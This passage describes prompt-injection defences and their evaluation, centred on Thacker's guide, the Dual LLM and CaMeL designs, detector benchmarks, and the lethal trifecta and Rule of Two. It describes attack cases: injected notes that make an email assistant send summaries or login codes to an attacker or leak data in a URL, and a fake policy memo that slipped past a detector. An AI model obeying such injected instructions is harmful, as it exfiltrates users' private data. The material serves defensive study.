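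Shared authorization does not stop an indirect injection, which acts with the victim's own permissions. If the assistant follows an instruction in a customer's ticket to refund $40, its request carries the employee's token. The check passes because the employee is allowed to issue $40 refunds. Similarly, an email assistant that forwards private messages to an attacker is using its owner's right to read and send mail. The token identifies whose session a request comes from, but not who wrote the instruction behind it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there.

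Read-only access stops both kinds of attacker from changing anything, as long as the database or service enforces it. It does not stop data from leaking, since even fetching a web page can send private data out in the URL.

Sandboxing confines the code an assistant runs to an isolated environment, so that a malicious program cannot take over the server, whether it came from a user's request or from instructions on a web page. Thacker warned that the sandbox would have to be nearly perfect, and thought OpenAI's Code Interpreter met that standard. The code can still read any private files inside the sandbox and send them out if the sandbox has internet access.

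Rate-limiting caps the number of requests each user can make. Thacker's first concern was people using a company's chatbot to get free access to the paid model behind it. He had "heard stories" of this costing as much as $25,000, but he named no company or source. He also recommended limits because his own attacks involved repeatedly tweaking one prompt or trying many in bulk. Limits help less against indirect injection, because an attacker can practise slowly on their own account and then send the victim a single email.

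For applications that need impactful functionality, Thacker pointed to the Dual LLM design, which Willison had proposed in April 2023. One model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the emails or web pages and has no tools. Ordinary code passes results between them under placeholder names, so the first model can have the program display a summary without seeing it. A hidden instruction in an email can corrupt the summary, but it cannot make the first model send anything.

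The design has a gap because if the second model extracts an email address and the first sends a document to it, the attacker may have chosen the address. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system addresses this by tracking where each value came from and checking it against a policy before a tool uses it. In April 2025, Willison called CaMeL a promising new direction after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

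### What became of the recommended tools

Thacker also named two tools, Nvidia's NeMo and Protect AI's Rebuff, which he thought had made significant progress and could give highly susceptible applications "a layer of protection".

Thacker presumably meant NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for controlling a language model's output, but the guide links to NeMo itself, which NVIDIA describes as a framework for training models. NVIDIA is still developing NeMo Guardrails and released version 0.22.0 in May 2026.

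Rebuff had four layers: rules for spotting suspicious text, a language model that examined each prompt, a database of earlier attacks, and secret marker strings that revealed when a prompt had leaked. Rebuff's developers called it a prototype that could not provide complete protection. Its last release came out in January 2024, and Protect AI archived the project on 16 May 2025, according to Cankurt's *Rebuff*. The company's successor tool, LLM Guard, is now archived too. Rebuff still installs and runs, but nobody updates it to handle new attacks.

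Abandonment is weak evidence about whether such tools work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, often against fixed lists of known attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used attacks that adapted. In one method, a program proposed injections, scored how close each came to working, kept the best and rewrote them. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

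Four of the 12 were detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. One injection that got past Protect AI's detector was a note claiming that company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. The note resembles an ordinary office memo, so a detector strict enough to block it would also block a lot of legitimate text.

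These figures don't predict how detectors would perform against everyday attacks, because the automated attacker saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider usually can't see. But the human competitors had limited feedback and still beat every defence they faced. Nasr and colleagues concluded that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks and are a useful but limited part of a defence. Their conclusion is close to Thacker's "layer of protection", but less hopeful about progress.

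Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied direct injection over a longer period. They put three secrets, such as a database access ID, into the developer's instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A separate attacking system running on the same model then tried to extract them, sending ten prompts a round for up to 500 rounds and learning from the replies. They recorded when each defence first allowed a severe leak, defined as a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Revealing all three secrets in one reply was enough to reach that score.

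| Defence | First severe leak |
|---|---|
| Input filter, combining banned patterns with a model that screens prompts | Round 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | Round 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | Round 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | Round 247 |
| Security rules both before and after the other instructions | Round 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |

The input filter, which failed first, closely resembles the prompt firewall Thacker proposed in April 2023. The defence that lasted 277 rounds leaked just once in its first 250 attacks, revealing only a fragment of its instructions, so a short test would have made it look safe.

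The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the developer's instructions. Its perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Deep and colleagues counted leaks by searching replies for exact matches, which is also how the filter finds them. They acknowledge that a reply with an encoded secret could pass the filter and still count as no leak. Most of them also work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. And the filter needs the exact text to block, which a developer has for a password but not for everything private in a customer's inbox.

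Layering defences did help. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none of the detected leaks contained a secret. The study's simplest advice was to keep secrets out of the prompt. The guide's question about internal-only data should lead developers to do the same.

Detectors continue to appear. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) lists thirteen related publications from April to July 2026, one of which reports 98.49% accuracy on a fixed set of 465 examples. Nasr and colleagues found this kind of evidence misleading.

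### Thacker's change of mind

The guide ended its list of defences with the hope that future software libraries would address prompt injection without slowing applications down much. Thacker was still somewhat hopeful in February 2025, when he predicted that a company would one day sell fast, accurate detection as a service. He also described a web page that makes an agent misuse another of its tools. He classed this as prompt injection that had no fix at the time, although developers could reduce the danger by barring the agent from further actions after it browsed the web.

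By November, Thacker regarded a missing restriction of that kind as the real bug. He argued that around 95% of the time, the vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection succeeds. The percentage is a rough estimate, not based on a count of cases. He said that he and other security researchers had been wrong to treat prompt injection as a stand-alone flaw that somebody could fix.

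His examples all involve an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker sends a message with a note for the AI, and the note takes effect when the user later asks for a summary of the inbox. Besides the markdown image leak, he described two ways for the data to get out:

- **Sending email.** The note tells the assistant to email the summary to the attacker, including a login code. The fix is to make the user approve every outgoing message.
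- **Fetching a web page.** The note tells the assistant to visit the attacker's site, with the summary in the address. The most secure fix is to allow no web requests at all, and the next best is to ask the user before each one. A third option, which Thacker said was becoming more common, is to let the model open addresses that the user supplied but none that it wrote itself.

The injected notes are almost identical, but fixing one bug leaves the other open. Thacker complained that companies that pay for bug reports were rejecting some as duplicates because they all mentioned prompt injection, which cost him and his friends money. He advised researchers to name the specific flaw, such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". He has a financial interest in this argument, but the advice also helps developers, who would otherwise fix one route and think they had fixed them all.

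Thacker still recommended telling the model to ignore instructions in outside content. He found that this helps but attackers can usually get around it, and he compared relying on it to "whack-a-mole".

Thacker made an exception for an AI security analyst, which an attacker's note could persuade to ignore a real threat. Restricting its tools would not prevent this, because the harm comes from its judgement. A person could review everything, but then the company would have no use for the AI analyst. Thacker accepted that prompt injection is itself the vulnerability in this case and in other applications where an AI makes critical decisions on user input without oversight. For these he fell back on better prompts, input filters and better-trained models, and on accepting the remaining risk.

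### Miessler's reply

Daniel Miessler, who had commented on the guide before its release, responded on 25 November 2025 in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* He began with a fair summary of Thacker's view, in which prompt injection is a hose that carries poisoned water into a garden, and the vulnerability is the plants' susceptibility to poison.

Miessler's main counterargument was a comparison with SQL injection, which security researchers classify as a vulnerability and not merely as a way of delivering attacks. Prompt injection and SQL injection both come from confusing data with instructions, so he argued that prompt injection should be classified as a vulnerability too.

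Miessler also argued that a risk remains a vulnerability even when people accept it. For example, the Pope's role requires him to walk through crowds, and being close to thousands of strangers makes him vulnerable. Calling this a vulnerability keeps people looking for alternatives, such as a body double. He hoped the same label would encourage work on new designs for AI systems, such as ones that sign trusted instructions or separate them from data in hardware.

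Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection explains the cause well but is less helpful for fixing it. Miessler noted that human language has no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection, and he considered prompt injection much worse for that reason. His label therefore gives the developer of an email assistant nothing to fix today beyond what Thacker had already listed.

Miessler also agrees with Thacker about bug reports, writing that a bounty program needs to see a specific attack and its impact. In practice, they differ over what remains after the repairs. If the shop removes its refund tool and blocks outside images, it has fixed two bugs by Thacker's reasoning. Miessler's reasoning implies that the shop still has a vulnerability, because any customer can influence what the assistant tells the staff, and that someone should keep it on the list of known risks and review it whenever the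 shop adds a tool. Miessler's approach is safer for a security team, while Thacker's is more useful to someone who has to fix a particular bug quickly.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two more short tests of an application's design, like the guide's, appeared in 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can steal the private data from an agent that has all three.

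Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) built on the trifecta and on a similarly named rule for Google's Chromium browser. It allows an agent no more than two of three capabilities within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. In Meta's example, a travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it must ask before booking anything and may not visit addresses it has constructed itself. The restriction on addresses is close to Thacker's third option for web requests.

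The tests give different results in two cases.

| Application | PIPE | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads untrusted input and can delete records, but has no private data | At risk | Outside its scope | Depends on whether the records count as a sensitive system |
| Reads untrusted input and private data, but has no way to send data out or change anything | At risk | Data theft not possible | Lower risk |

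In the first case PIPE gives the clearest warning, because deleting a record is a state-changing action. The trifecta, which concerns only data theft, doesn't cover this danger, as Willison acknowledged when he praised Meta's rule for including changes of state. He then objected that Meta's diagram labelled any combination of two properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm without access to private data.

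Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any sensitive system counts as the second property, so an agent without it can change only things that do not matter, such as the contents of a sandbox. On this reading, an agent that can delete a company's real orders has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". The clarification is sound, but a developer who thinks only of private data could still misclassify an agent.

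The second case depends on who is attacking. If a stranger has hidden instructions in a document, the data cannot reach the stranger, so the other two tests are correct and PIPE's warning is too broad. The remaining risk is deception, which Meta explicitly leaves outside its rule. But if the attacker is the user, the data can leak through the assistant's reply. For example, an employee can get an assistant to reveal a colleague's salary without any outside connection. PIPE covers this case with its question about whose data the application uses, and the remedy is shared authorization.

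The "no way out" condition is also hard to meet. Willison counts loading an image or showing a clickable link as external communication, and his definition is easier to apply than the guide's "out-of-bound requests". Meta warns that a design can follow its rule and still fail, for example when a user approves a request without reading it. Thacker's fixes for email and web requests have the same weakness wherever they rely on approval.

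### Reception

The guide has had a modest readership. Two undated copies of GitHub's figures on other sites show 359 and 541 stars (bookmarks) for Thacker's repository. The copy with the higher figure says the repository was created and last updated two years earlier, which suggests that Thacker revised the guide little after publishing it. There is little other evidence of its influence, and it is unclear whether any newsletter, course or academic paper cites it. Meta credited Chromium and Willison as inspirations for its rule and did not mention PIPE.
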